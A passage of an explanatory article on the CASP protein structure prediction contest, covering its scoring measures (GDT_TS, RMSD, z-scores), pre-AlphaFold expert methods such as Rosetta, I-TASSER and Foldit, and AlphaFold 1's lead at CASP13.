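# AlphaFold against tool-using expert teams at CASP13 and CASP14

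## How CASP tests predictions and measures a lead

AlphaFold is an artificial intelligence system from the London company DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, is a blind test of such predictions. It has run every two years since 1994, most recently as CASP17 in 2026, and typically draws about a hundred research groups. DeepMind finished first with AlphaFold at CASP13 in 2018 and with a redesigned version, AlphaFold 2, at CASP14 in 2020.

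The groups ranked below AlphaFold were experts with their own prediction software. How far ahead of people with strong tools was AlphaFold, and what does its lead imply about the broader claim that AI outperforms people with tools in science?

Both answers depend on what CASP measures. The same lead can look enormous on one CASP score and moderate on another without either score being wrong.

### Proteins, folds and templates

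A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty standard kinds. Their order is the protein's sequence, which biologists write as a string of letters, and each position in the chain is a residue. Most chains fold into a compact shape, the protein's structure. Parts of the chain coil into helices or stretch into strands that lie side by side as sheets, and the overall arrangement of these helices and strands is the protein's fold. Many proteins, particularly long ones, consist of several domains, which are compact units that fold independently and that evolution reuses in different combinations.

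A protein's structure largely determines what it does, but finding one structure by experiment can take months or years. The main methods are X-ray crystallography (firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein), cryo-electron microscopy (imaging frozen molecules) and nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR). Laboratories deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank (PDB). It held about 2,800 structures at the time of the first CASP and almost 175,000 during CASP14, according to *Target classification in the 14th round of the critical assessment* (Kinch, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2021). Sequences are far cheaper to obtain. *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* (Wuyun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports over 250 million known sequences and about 210,000 structures in the PDB, less than 0.1% of the number of sequences. Researchers use prediction to try to fill this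 gap.

Two kinds of evidence help a predictor. One is a template, the known structure of a related protein. Wuyun and colleagues describe template-based modelling in four steps: find a related protein in the PDB, align the two sequences, copy the template's structure wherever they match, then build the unmatched stretches and refine the whole model. When the two sequences share 30 per cent or more of their residues, ordinary sequence comparison is usually enough to find the template. Below that level, predictors need more sensitive search methods, and any template they find may differ a good deal from the target.

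The other kind of evidence comes from evolution. Related proteins in different species have similar but not identical sequences. A multiple sequence alignment (MSA) puts each sequence in its own row, with matching positions in the same column. If residues 20 and 95 touch in the folded protein, a change at one may require a compensating change at the other, so columns 20 and 95 tend to vary together. Programs can detect such pairs and use them as clues to which parts of the chain lie close together, even if nobody has solved a related structure. Free modelling, which means predicting the structure of proteins without a usable template, came to depend heavily on these clues.

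### How a round runs

A round starts with CASP collecting targets from laboratories that solve protein structures. For CASP14, it asked them for details of structures they expected to make public before 15 September 2020, so that predictors could work on the sequences while the structures were still private. *Target highlights in CASP13* reports that 36 laboratories in 14 countries offered 75 proteins and protein complexes for the 2018 round. CASP cancelled eight because the structure was not ready in time or relevant information came out too early.

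The test stays blind only until a laboratory publishes its own work on a target. Early publication affected two of the first four entries on CASP's 2018 target list. The organisers cancelled T0952 the day after its release because a paper had appeared. They kept T0950 for the automatic entrants but withdrew it for everyone else because a paper on it came out before their later deadline.

Deadlines depend on the kind of entrant. A server is a program that receives the sequence automatically and must return its models within 72 hours. A human group usually has three weeks. CASP released the sequence of T0949, the first target of 2018, on 1 May. Submissions closed on 4 May for servers and on 21 May for human groups.

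Human groups can also see the servers' models. Under the rules in CASP's *Questions and Answers* for CASP13, which CASP repeated for CASP14, the organisers release these models in batches after the server deadline. After two days they release up to 20 models that span the whole range of accuracy, after four days the 150 that a consensus program rates best, and after six days all of them. On that schedule, a human group working on T0949 could have had every server model by 10 May, with eleven days left to choose among them, combine them or improve them. CASP explicitly allows this if the group credits the original prediction, so an expert team's entry may rely on other laboratories' software as well as its own.

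Under CASP's *Registration Instructions*, human groups may use "any combination of human knowledge and machine methods", whereas servers must run without intervention. But human input in the three-week stage "now appears to be rare", according to *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019), the organisers' overview of CASP13. We can therefore use the "human" label to tell which deadline a group worked to and what the rules permitted, but not how often anyone adjusted a model by hand. For CASP14, CASP counted 138 registered expert groups and 82 servers.

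The organisers give priority in the all-groups track to sequences with little similarity to known proteins, and they reserve some easier targets for servers alone. Each group may submit up to five models per target and must say which is its first choice. The first choice matters because a biologist who receives five different shapes needs to know which one to trust, and only the first model's score tests whether the group knew which was best.

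Independent assessors then compare the models with the experimental structures. They may not compete in the part of the experiment they judge, and participants may not contact them directly. During the assessment, the assessors do not know whose models they are scoring.

Before scoring, CASP splits many targets into evaluation units, usually single domains, and scores each separately. Otherwise, a model that got the shapes of two domains right but the angle between them wrong would score badly when superimposed on the whole structure. In CASP14, the assessors split the bacterial protein T1053, which had one domain that resembled known structures by sequence and another, a bundle of helices, that did not. The assessors base the decision partly on the submitted models. They tended to keep domains together when groups predicted them about as well combined as separately and templates with the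 same combination existed. CASP14 had 96 evaluation units.

Each unit then goes into a class. CASP14 had four, and Kinch and colleagues give the count for each:

- template-based, easy (27 units): a good template is easy to find;
- template-based, hard (31): a template exists, but it is more distant;
- the borderline class, FM/TBM (15): only a remote relative has a known structure;
- free modelling, FM (23): no recognisable relative has one.

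The assessors assigned each unit to a difficulty class by its similarity in sequence and structure to the best available templates, and by the average score of the 20 best servers on it. "Hard" therefore partly means hard for that year's automatic programs. A protein without any template can still be easy to predict if it is just a pair of helices side by side. From CASP15 in 2022, the organisers assigned the classes automatically, with a procedure that imitated the earlier judgements, as *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* explains.

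### GDT_TS and RMSD

To score a model, CASP lays it over the experimental structure and measures how far apart the two are at each residue. The standard score uses one atom per residue, the alpha carbon, which is part of the chain's backbone. Distances are given in ångströms (Å). An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.

The score is GDT_TS, short for global distance test, total score. Let P1 be the percentage of residues whose alpha carbon lies within 1 Å of its position in the experimental structure, and let P2, P4 and P8 be the percentages within 2, 4 and 8 Å. Then

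GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4.

A model with 50 per cent of its residues within 1 Å, 70 per cent within 2 Å, 85 per cent within 4 Å and 95 per cent within 8 Å has a GDT_TS of 75, the average of the four percentages. The percentages are cumulative, so a residue within 1 Å counts four times, one that is 3 Å off counts twice, and one that is more than 8 Å off does not count at all, however large the error.

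A model can be laid over the experimental structure in many ways, and the score should reflect the best fit. *A fully automated benchmarking suite to compare macromolecular complexes* describes the search for it. The program takes a short stretch of residues, finds the rotation and shift that best fit it to the experimental structure, and applies them to the whole model. It then selects all residues within the threshold, fits again on those, and repeats until the set stops changing. It does this from many starting stretches and reports the largest set it finds. A model with one badly misplaced end can therefore still get full credit for the part that is right.

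The older measure, root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), lacks this tolerance. It squares the distance at every residue, averages the squares and takes the square root, so a few large errors outweigh the rest. If a model of a 100-residue protein puts 95 residues 0.9 Å from their true positions and leaves a loose tail of five residues 20 Å away, its RMSD is about 4.6 Å, which suggests a mediocre model, while its GDT_TS is 95.

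DeepMind's headline figures use a compromise, RMSD at 95 per cent coverage. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) fit the model to the structure, keep the 95 per cent of alpha carbons with the smallest errors, and fit again on those, repeating this for five rounds. They then calculate the RMSD of the remaining residues, which would be 0.9 Å for the invented protein because the tail is excluded. They leave out 5 per cent because crystals sometimes distort the loose parts of a protein, so a disagreement there may not be an error in the model. They acknowledge, though, that in some cases the discarded residues will contain genuine errors. A lower RMSD means a closer match, as does a higher GDT_TS.

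Proteopedia's *Calculating GDT TS* quotes a rule of thumb for interpreting GDT_TS: random predictions score about 20, the right gross topology about 50, and accurate topology about 70, while scores above 90 require getting nearly all the details right, including the side chains (the parts of each amino acid that stick out from the backbone and do much of the chemistry). CASP's assessors use similar thresholds. In *Topology evaluation of models for difficult targets in the 14th round*, Kinch, Pei and colleagues (2021) counted scores above 45 as correct topology and above 70 as high quality.

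A model with a GDT_TS of 50 shows roughly how the helices and strands fit together. That can be enough to recognise a distant relative and guess at the protein's function, but is little use for designing a drug to fit a particular pocket. At 70, most of the backbone follows the right path, but some loops or ends are misplaced. At 90, the model is about as close to the experimental structure as can be expected. In the CASP14 overview, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) equate a GDT_TS of 90 with an RMSD of roughly 1.5 Å over all residues, about the width of a carbon atom, and a GDT_TS of 80 with about 2.5 Å.

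They also treat a score of about 90 as the limit of what the comparison can measure, since experimental structures contain errors too. Above that, a difference of a few points between two models may reflect the experiment more than the prediction. For one NMR target in CASP14, the best computed models scored very low against the laboratory's structure but fit the underlying measurements better than that structure did.

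Models with similar scores can also have different kinds of error. Two models from CASP14, by different groups and for different proteins, had GDT_TS values of 75.5 and 72.7. According to Kinch and colleagues, the first matched its target to 2.1 Å RMSD over 99 per cent of the chain, so its errors were small but spread across nearly the whole protein. The second matched to 2.7 Å over only 75 per cent, and the rest of the protein fell outside the match. Which model is more useful depends on which part of the protein a biologist is studying.

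CASP also has a stricter version of GDT_TS, called GDT_HA (high accuracy), which uses thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. If 20 per cent of the residues in the first worked example lie within 0.5 Å, the model scores 56 on GDT_HA, compared with 75 on GDT_TS. A group that excels at fine detail will show a larger lead on GDT_HA.

### From scores to a ranking

A score of 60 can be excellent for a protein that every other group predicts badly, but poor for an easy one. To combine results across targets, CASP converts each score into a z-score, the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the average of all models for the same domain. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely the scores vary.

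CASP's *TS Analysis*, the table that ranks the groups in CASP14, gives the procedure. For a ranking by first models it goes as follows:

1. For each domain, compute z-scores from the raw scores of all first models.
2. Remove the models with a z-score below −2, as outliers.
3. Compute the mean and the standard deviation again from the models that remain, and with them new z-scores.
4. Raise every z-score below a floor to the value of that floor, which is either −2 or 0.

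A group's total is then the sum of its z-scores over all domains.

Without step 2, a few failed models would shrink the differences in z-score among the competent ones. Suppose that nine models of a domain score 56, 57, 58 and so on up to 64, and that a tenth, from a program that crashed halfway, scores 10. The mean of all ten is 55 and the SD is about 15, so the best model, at 64, has a z-score of only 0.6. Step 2 removes the failed model, whose z-score is about −3. The remaining nine have a mean of 60 and an SD of about 2.6, which raises the best model's z-score to 1.5.

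The floor on z-scores determines how much a bad model lowers a group's total. *Evaluation of template-based modeling in CASP13* (Croll, Sammito and colleagues, 2019) resets negative z-scores to zero to reduce the penalty for groups that try new methods. If an experimental program fails on half of its targets, those failures don't lower its total, as they would with a floor of −2. The floor also determines the penalty for not submitting a model. In the CASP14 table, one group modelled only one domain out of 92 and earned a z-score of 0.73 for it. Its total is 0.73 with a floor of 0, but −181.3 with a floor of −2, because each of the 91 missing domains then counts as −2. The two versions differ little for groups that modelled every domain and did well.

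Assessors often apply the same procedure to a mixture of scores. For the difficult targets of CASP14 in 2020, Kinch and colleagues combined GDT_TS with a second measure of topology and a lightly weighted measure of physical realism, which penalises models whose atoms overlap. They tried 25 scoring schemes, and the same seven groups took the top seven places in 20 of them. The choice of formula therefore had little effect on which groups came top, but it did affect the size of the gaps between them.

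### What the measures can hide

A z-score depends on the field as much as on the model. If the field averages 40 points of GDT_TS on a hard protein, with an SD of 10, a model that scores 60 is 20 points above average and has a z-score of 2. If the field averages 85 on an easy protein, with an SD of 5, a model that scores 90 is 5 points above average and has a z-score of 1. The second model is much more accurate, but its z-score is half as high. If the SD on the easy protein were 2.5, the same 5-point lead would give a z-score of 2, equal to that of the 20-point lead on the hard protein, although it would be less useful to a biologist.

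A group therefore earns its largest z-scores on proteins that it predicts well and others predict badly. A method that succeeds on exactly the same proteins as its rivals gets z-scores near zero, however good its models are. This is a reasonable way to reward progress, but it gives newcomers with a different approach an advantage over groups that share a well-tried one.

The field is also an odd group to measure a lead against. CASP discourages the same people from registering several groups but allows it for a good reason, and many laboratories did so in CASP14, so some teams' methods count several times in the average. The ranking of 146 entries also includes groups whose models were never competitive. AlphaFold's distance from this average is therefore a poor measure of its lead over the best expert team, which has to be measured by the gap to the runner-up.

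Z-score totals from different CASP rounds are not comparable. The total grows with the number of domains, and a group's z-scores can still fall when its predictions improve greatly between rounds if everyone else's improve more.

Plain averages of GDT_TS avoid this dependence on the field, but easy targets dominate them. In CASP14, 58 of the 96 evaluation units belonged to the two template-based classes. In a hypothetical round of 60 easy and 40 hard domains, suppose two groups both average 90 on the easy ones, but on the hard ones the first averages 60 (mostly correct folds) and the second 40 (mostly wrong folds). Their overall averages are 78 and 70, only eight points apart, even though the first group can predict new folds and the second mostly cannot. Reporting each class separately shows this difference, but each class then contains only a few dozen proteins.

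The two measures can even produce different winners. Suppose groups A and B both score above the field's average on every domain in a round of ten. B beats A by 3 points on each of nine easy domains, where the field's standard deviation is 1.5. A beats B by 40 points on the tenth, a hard domain where the standard deviation is 10. A wins by 13 points on total GDT_TS, but B wins by 14 on summed z-score, because B leads by two standard deviations on each of the nine easy domains and A leads by four on the hard one.

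Average scores are also hard to compare between rounds because each round has new proteins. In his blog post *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi called his own use of mean GDT_TS problematic for this reason. Kinch and colleagues' paper on target classification found that almost half of the CASP13 units belonged to the same close family as a known structure, against a quarter in CASP14. It also found that viral proteins, which evolve fast and tend to be hard to predict, made up 44 per cent of the CASP14 set. Croll and colleagues point out that as predictors get better at placing two domains relative to each other, assessors split fewer targets, so the units become larger and more complex. Both effects make later rounds harder, so a rise in average score from 2018 to 2020 probably understates the progress.

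CASP's progress charts plot the best model that any group submitted for each target. Comparing AlphaFold with the best other entry on each protein therefore means comparing it with a composite that no team could have submitted, because nobody knew in advance which of the hundred-odd entries would be best. AlphaFold's lead over this composite cannot be larger than its lead over any actual rival, and is usually smaller. A biologist in 2018 or 2020 who wanted the best available prediction without AlphaFold would have had to pick one team's first model or find a way to choose among many, and the resulting accuracy would have been somewhere between that of a single team and that of the composite.

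## What the expert teams could do before AlphaFold

After AlphaFold, the best team at CASP13 in 2018 was Yang Zhang's laboratory at the University of Michigan, whose human group finished with a summed z-score of 107.6, according to CASP. MULTICOM, the human group of Jianlin Cheng's laboratory at the University of Missouri, scored 99.5. Two servers from Zhang's laboratory, QUARK and Zhang-Server, followed with 91.0 and 89.0. These servers ran without human help and outscored every expert team except DeepMind, Zhang's human group and MULTICOM.

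The accuracy of these teams' models depended mostly on whether a template existed. Pearce and Zhang (2021) give typical figures in *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*. If the target shared more than half of its residues with the template, the backbone could be within about 1 Å of the experimental structure. If it shared 30 to 50 per cent, about 85 per cent of the core was usually within 2 to 5 Å. Accuracy fell sharply when it shared less than 30 per cent. By their count, models in the three rounds before CASP14 reached experimental quality for an average of about 20 per cent of proteins with templates and for none without templates.

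### Rosetta

Rosetta, from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, was the best-known program for predicting the structures of proteins without a template. Its successes included T0581, a free-modelling target in CASP9 in 2010.

Rosetta starts with the target's sequence as a fully extended chain. For each short window of the sequence, usually three or nine residues, it searches known structures for stretches with a similar sequence and copies their shapes. These fragments can come from proteins unrelated to the target, because a short run of amino acids tends to take only a few shapes, and most of them already occur in the Protein Data Bank.

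The difficulty is combining the fragments. Suppose a protein of about 100 residues needs eleven fragments of nine residues each, with 25 candidates for each place. That makes 25 to the power of 11 combinations, or more than two million billion. Rosetta can't try them all, so it uses a Monte Carlo search, a long series of random trial moves. Each move swaps one fragment for another, which bends the chain at that point and swings the rest to a new position.

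An energy function scores the result. It favours models that bury water-repelling residues in the core and form hydrogen bonds, and it penalises atoms that overlap. Rosetta always accepts a move that lowers the energy. If a move raises the energy by ΔE, Rosetta accepts it with probability

exp(−ΔE / T),

where T, the "temperature", controls how often the search goes uphill. With T at 2, a rise of 2 units has a 37 per cent chance of acceptance and a rise of 10 has less than 1 per cent. Without uphill moves, the search would stop at the first shape that no single move could improve, which is rarely the right one.

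Most runs still end in a wrong fold, so researchers run the search many thousands of times from different random starts, group similar results into clusters, and choose among the clusters by size and energy. The Baker laboratory used Rosetta@home, a network of volunteers' home computers, to do this.

*Crystal structure of a monomeric retroviral protease solved by protein folding game* (Khatib, DiMaio and colleagues, 2011) reports that Rosetta's search produced a remarkably accurate model of T0581. But the server ranked that model fourth of the five it submitted, so a ranking by first models would have given Rosetta no credit for it.

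By 2018 the Baker laboratory's server, Robetta, had much more data to work with. CASP's *Critical Assessment of Techniques for Protein Structure Prediction* (2018), which collects the CASP13 groups' method descriptions, reports that the laboratory had merged public sequence collections into a database of seven billion sequences. It had also built models for about 1,500 protein families with no experimental structure, to use as extra templates. Robetta first split the target into domains. It modelled each domain from templates and, if the domain was difficult, also from fragments. It then ranked the candidates with ProQ2, a program that estimates a model's accuracy.

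### I-TASSER and QUARK

Zhang's main program, I-TASSER, starts from templates it finds by threading, including distantly related ones that ordinary sequence comparison misses. A threading program describes each position in a known structure by whether it is buried or on the surface and whether it belongs to a helix or a strand. It then matches the target's sequence to those positions and scores how well each amino acid fits.

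From the accounts by Pearce and Zhang and in the CASP13 abstracts, a target passes through I-TASSER as follows:

1. LOMETS, a set of several threading programs, proposes templates. The programs can go wrong in many different ways, so a template on which they agree is more likely to be right.
2. I-TASSER cuts out the stretches where target and template align, and discards the rest of the template.
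3. A Monte Carlo search reassembles these pieces and builds the missing stretches. It runs many copies at different temperatures and lets them swap places, so that a copy stuck in a poor shape can heat up and escape.
4. SPICKER, a clustering program, groups the resulting models and takes the centre of the largest cluster.
5. I-TASSER compares this central model with the whole PDB. Known structures that resemble it become additional templates for a second round of assembly.
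6. A short simulation of atomic motion cleans up the details.

Reassembly was the important advance. Before I-TASSER entered CASP7 in 2006, the assessors had complained that models came no closer to the target than the template they started from. Pearce and Zhang say I-TASSER was one of the first methods to regularly move a template towards the true structure. Zhang wrote I-TASSER, so he is partly judging his own work, but his server's record at CASP supports the claim.

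A target like T0581, with no recognisable relative, needed QUARK, the same laboratory's program for free modelling. Like Rosetta, QUARK uses a Monte Carlo search to assemble fragments from unrelated proteins, but its fragments range from one residue to 20. In 2018 the laboratory also used QUARK to check templates for hard targets. The pipeline built models from fragments alone and ranked a template higher if it resembled them, because a fold reached by two such different methods is probably right.

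### Contacts from evolution

Rosetta and QUARK had the same trouble with larger proteins. Random moves rarely bring together two parts of the chain that are far apart in the sequence, and the energy function gives little guidance until they almost touch. Predictors needed to know in advance which residues to bring together.

Correlated mutations in a multiple sequence alignment indicate which residues are in contact, since residues that touch tend to change together. Predictors usually count two residues as in contact if they are within 8 Å of each other.

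Simple correlation also picks up pairs that don't touch. If residue A touches B, and B touches C, then A and C will vary together too. If the correlation between A and B is 0.5 and that between B and C is also 0.5, the chain through B alone produces a correlation of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 between A and C. An observed value of 0.25 is therefore no reason to think that A and C touch. Direct coupling analysis makes this correction for all pairs of positions at once and keeps only the correlation that doesn't come through other positions.

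Coupling analysis needs an alignment with many varied sequences to work well. Neural networks helped when there were few. A contact map is a square grid with one row and one column per residue, and each cell shows whether two residues are in contact, so programs can treat the map much like an image. Real maps have regular patterns, such as the diagonal line of contacts produced by two neighbouring strands. If coupling analysis detects four contacts on such a line, a network trained on known structures can fill in the missing ones and discard isolated false signals.

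*Deep learning methods in protein structure prediction* (Torrisi, Pollastri and Le, 2020) traces the use of neural networks for predicting helices and strands back to the 1980s. *Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2019), by the team that built MULTICOM, dates the arrival of deep learning in contact prediction to CASP10 in 2012. The large gains came when laboratories fed coupling scores into deep convolutional networks, a type of network developed for images.

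RaptorX-Contact, from Jinbo Xu's group in Chicago, was the best contact predictor at CASP12 in 2016, according to a rival group's abstract for CASP13. It used a residual network, in which shortcuts between layers make it possible to train a much deeper network. Xu's group also ran it as a public web server. A team at Rice University used that server, with the default settings, to predict contacts for its own method, which simulated the physics of folding.

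MULTICOM's network, DNCON2, takes 56 grids of information about pairs of residues, including coupling scores from three programs. Its first layer of networks estimates the probability that each pair is closer than each of five distances: 6, 7.5, 8, 8.5 and 10 Å. A second network combines these estimates with the original grids into a final map for the 8 Å threshold.

AlphaContact, a smaller CASP13 entry from the University of Illinois with no connection to AlphaFold, gives an idea of the size of the improvement. Its developers compared their network with CCMpred, a standard coupling program, on 25 proteins from CASP12. They considered only pairs more than 23 positions apart in the chain, and scored the most confident predictions, one for every five residues in the protein. CCMpred was right 25 per cent of the time and the network 51 per cent. For a protein of 150 residues, that is about 8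 correct contacts out of 30 with CCMpred and 15 with the network. On 228 proteins from CASP10 and CASP11, CCMpred was right 51 per cent of the time and the network 77 per cent.

Mortuza, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Improving fragment-based ab initio protein structure assembly using low-accuracy contact-map predictions*, tested whether predicted contacts lead to better structures by running QUARK with and without them on 247 proteins. The version with contacts, C-QUARK, competed at CASP13 under the name QUARK. They counted a fold as correct if its TM-score, which measures similarity to the true structure on a scale from 0 to 1, was above 0.5. QUARK folded 71 of the 247 proteins correctly (29 per cent), and C-QUARK folded 186 (75 per cent), including all 71 that QUARK did.

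Predicted contacts helped most on longer proteins, where random search is weakest. They raised the average TM-score from 0.347 to 0.604 for proteins longer than 150 residues, and from 0.467 to 0.607 for the rest. In one 188-residue protein, helices at the two ends of the chain pack against each other. QUARK left them far apart and got the fold wrong, with a TM-score of 0.295. C-QUARK used the predicted contacts to bring the ends together and scored 0.793.

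Predicted contacts helped even when most of them were wrong. For 46 of the proteins, less than 30 per cent of the predicted long-range contacts were correct, yet C-QUARK folded 20 of them, compared with 9 for QUARK. The developers ran this test themselves on structures that were already public, so it is weaker evidence than a blind result. But the two versions differ mainly in their use of contacts, so the test shows the effect of contacts more clearly than any CASP ranking can.

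Hou and colleagues call contact prediction and deep learning the key reasons for MULTICOM's third place at CASP13. They also found that for large proteins with complicated folds, building the model directly from the predicted contacts worked better than using them to guide a fragment search. A fragment search can fail to find the right fold even with many correct contacts.

The expert teams were already using deep learning and sharing their programs when DeepMind arrived. Zhang-Server's contact maps combined the laboratory's own residual network with four other programs, including DNCON2, from its closest rival. MULTICOM also used neural networks to choose among finished models. Its program DeepRank, trained on server models from earlier CASP rounds, predicts each candidate's GDT_TS from its agreement with the predicted contacts and the results of twelve other quality checks. The teams mostly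 predicted whether two residues touched, while AlphaFold 1 predicted how far apart they were.

### What people added

The rules let human groups use expert judgement at several points. When threading programs disagreed, a person could choose the template. People could also search the biological literature for clues. For example, if experiments show that three residues far apart in the chain bind the same metal ion, a model that separates them in space must be wrong. Experts could also decide where one domain ended and the next began, and choose which model to submit first.

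The CASP13 abstracts describe what some expert teams did. The MESHI group at Ben-Gurion University superimposed the best server models, looked for the domain boundaries by eye, and joined the best version of each domain, often from different servers. The McGuffin group at the University of Reading used predicted binding sites to help check its models by hand. In CASP's separate refinement contest, where groups try to improve a given model, members of the Baker laboratory chose regions to rebuild and changed the strategy for individual targets.

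The groups didn't always have time for such work. The MESHI group planned to make hundreds of variants of the best server models and score them all. It often ran out of time and instead submitted the server models that its program ranked highest, after a routine clean-up.

Comparing a laboratory's human group with its own servers is one way to estimate the value of human involvement. The table gives summed z-scores, with a floor of −2, from the CASP13 and CASP14 results.

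| Laboratory | Round | Human group | Best server | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | CASP13 | 107.6 | 91.0 (QUARK) | 16.6 |
| Zhang | CASP14 | 67.9 | 60.9 (Zhang-Server) | 7.0 |
| MULTICOM | CASP13 | 99.5 | 29.1 (MULTICOM-CONSTRUCT) | 70.4 |
| MULTICOM | CASP14 | 63.3 | 22.6 (MULTICOM-DEEP) | 40.7 |
| Baker | CASP13 | 58.5 | 39.2 (BAKER-ROSETTASERVER) | 19.3 |
| Baker | CASP14 | 90.8 | 46.2 (BAKER-ROSETTASERVER) | 44.6 |

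Zhang's laboratory is the most informative case because its servers were so strong. At CASP13 its human group led Zhang-Server by 18.6, or 0.18 standard deviations per domain. If the field's scores on a domain had a standard deviation of 10 points of GDT_TS, the lead would be less than 2 points. At CASP14 the human group's lead over Zhang-Server shrank to 7.0, or 0.08 standard deviations per domain. It led QUARK, which scored 60.0, by 7.9.

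Totals from different rounds aren't strictly comparable, and AlphaFold 2's presence in CASP14 increased the standard deviation, which narrowed the gaps between other groups' scores. But AlphaFold 2 was on average 2.65 standard deviations above the mean. One such entry among more than a hundred increases the standard deviation by only a few per cent, which is too little to explain a lead that shrank by more than half.

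The groups' own descriptions show that human expertise does not explain these gaps for the two leaders. The Zhang human group in CASP13 used the same pipeline as Zhang-Server, except that it started from the models of all the CASP servers instead of its own threading templates. The group describes the procedure as fully automated and says it entered partly to see how much the starting templates mattered. Its lead of 18.6 therefore measures the value of other laboratories' models, along with any benefit from the longer deadline.

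MULTICOM's much larger gap has a similar explanation. Hou and colleagues list four differences between the human group and the servers. The human group evaluated the models of all CASP13 servers, adjusted the domain boundaries to match the best of those models, rebuilt the side chains consistently, and refined the final choices. Programs can do all of this, and Hou and colleagues mention no reading of the literature or choosing by eye. MULTICOM's three servers ranked their own models differently, yet all finished between 24.8 and 29.1. The ranking method evidently made little difference as long as the candidates came from one laboratory, so most of the human group's gain probably came from the larger pool of models.

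The McGuffin group benefited in the same way. Its server, IntFOLD5, scored 7.4 at CASP13, while its human group, which ranked and refined the models from all servers, scored 81.6 and came sixth. A laboratory whose own server was far from the top could therefore come close to the leaders if it was good at recognising the best models from other groups.

An earlier round, CASP11 in 2014, also showed no sign of a large human advantage. Keasar, McGuffin and colleagues (2018), in *An analysis and evaluation of the WeFold collaborative for protein structure prediction*, compared Zhang's human group with two servers from the same laboratory on single-domain targets. The servers did slightly better when each group was judged by the best of its five models, but the differences were not statistically significant.

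None of these comparisons isolates the effect of human judgement. To measure it, a laboratory would have to enter twice with the same software, starting models and time, and let people intervene in only one entry. Some groups may have gained a good deal from careful inspection, but the strongest expert teams in 2018 had built excellent automatic systems and largely let them run without intervening during the contest.

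The Baker laboratory ranked only 18th at CASP13 by summed z-score, even though it had developed the famous program Rosetta. It submitted models for 102 of the 104 domains, and each missing domain counted as −2. If it had scored its usual average on those two, its total would have been about 63.7, enough for 15th place. The McGuffin and MESHI groups, which worked from other laboratories' server models, both finished above it. The Baker laboratory rose to second at CASP14, by which time it had its own neural network, trRosetta.

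### Foldit players

The most direct test of human skill at CASP came from players of Foldit, most of whom had no training in biochemistry. In this online game, players pull, twist and rebuild a protein on screen, and Rosetta's energy function provides the score. In the interview *Protein designer David Baker*, Baker traces the game to letters from Rosetta@home volunteers who had watched their computers fold proteins as a screen saver and thought they could do better.

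Foldit entered CASP9 as a separate group and attempted targets with fewer than 165 residues. Khatib and colleagues, who included the game's developers, reported that players did worse than the best methods on proteins with templates. The players spent much of their effort lowering the energy, which pushed the outer parts of the chain away from the shapes found in related proteins.

On free-modelling targets, players started from the Rosetta server's five models, and most players got stuck. Rosetta had already minimised the energy of these models, so almost any change made the score worse. Players could raise their score only by making tiny adjustments to a fold that was usually wrong.

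The exception was T0581, for which a team called the Void Crushers recognised that the server's fourth-ranked model was the good one, moved a misplaced helix at the end of the chain, and submitted the best model from any group. The same team produced the best model for TR624, the hardest refinement target of the round, but only after the developers had disrupted the starting model so that players were no longer trapped in its energy minimum.

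Foldit players achieved their most celebrated result after CASP9, outside the competition. For over a decade, researchers had failed to solve the crystal structure of a 114-residue protein-cutting enzyme from a monkey virus, because they had no model accurate enough to interpret the X-ray data. Foldit players had three weeks to improve ten rough models from NMR experiments. A player called spvincent corrected the strands, his teammate grabhorn improved the core, and mimi tucked in a loop. The resulting model was good enough for the researchers to finish the structure within days. People with tools had succeeded where automatic methods had failed, but they started from experimental data, which CASP doesn't provide for its ordinary targets.

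Foldit players returned for CASP10 and CASP11 as part of WeFold, a collaboration in which laboratories joined their methods into shared pipelines. Keasar and colleagues report that in CASP11 the players covered fewer than half of the targets for human groups. As volunteers, they couldn't work through proteins as fast as CASP released them, and their computers couldn't handle the larger ones. None of the WeFold pipelines ranked high that year.

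The refinement results were better. For all 22 refinement targets they attempted, players produced at least one model closer to the experimental structure than the starting model. However, that figure counts the best of a huge number of models, which could be identified only by comparing them with the experimental structure. The pipelines had to select models without that information, and even with five submissions per target, they improved on the starting model in only 58 to 71 per cent of cases.

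The automatic filter sometimes discarded models that were much better than any it kept. For one ordinary target, T0822, it discarded models that scored almost 29 points of GDT_TS higher than the best one it kept, because they had a high Rosetta energy and looked very different from the lowest-energy model. Two Foldit teams that picked their own models by hand did better than pipelines that pooled every team's models and filtered them automatically. The sample is small, with few targets in common, but it suggests that people could sometimes recognise a good fold that the energy function had scored poorly.

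Foldit did not compete in CASP13. After the results came out, the player Susume started a thread on the game's forum titled *Google-owned AI DeepMind wins CASP 13 protein folding competition*. In it, spvincent wrote that Foldit had not done particularly well in earlier rounds and that taking part had meant a lot of extra work for the Baker laboratory. A Foldit staff member added that most CASP targets exceeded the game's limit of about 180 residues.

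Players did try at least one protein from that round, T1022s1. According to *Building de novo cryo-electron microscopy structures collaboratively with citizen scientists*, they could not get close to the true structure with only the server models, but they found the correct fold when they also had a density map from cryo-electron microscopy, which shows the protein's rough outline.

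## CASP13 in 2018: a clear lead on the hardest proteins only

DeepMind entered CASP13 as group A7D. Its summed z-score over all 104 domains was about 12 per cent higher than that of the runner-up, Zhang's human group. The margin was about 42 per cent on the 43 domains without a good template. The best template-based methods were still ahead on the easiest proteins.

### How AlphaFold 1 worked

Like its rivals, AlphaFold 1 started from the correlated mutations in a multiple sequence alignment. It used neither templates nor the models from other groups' servers that Zhang's human group and MULTICOM both relied on. Senior, Evans and colleagues (2020) describe the method in detail in *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning*.

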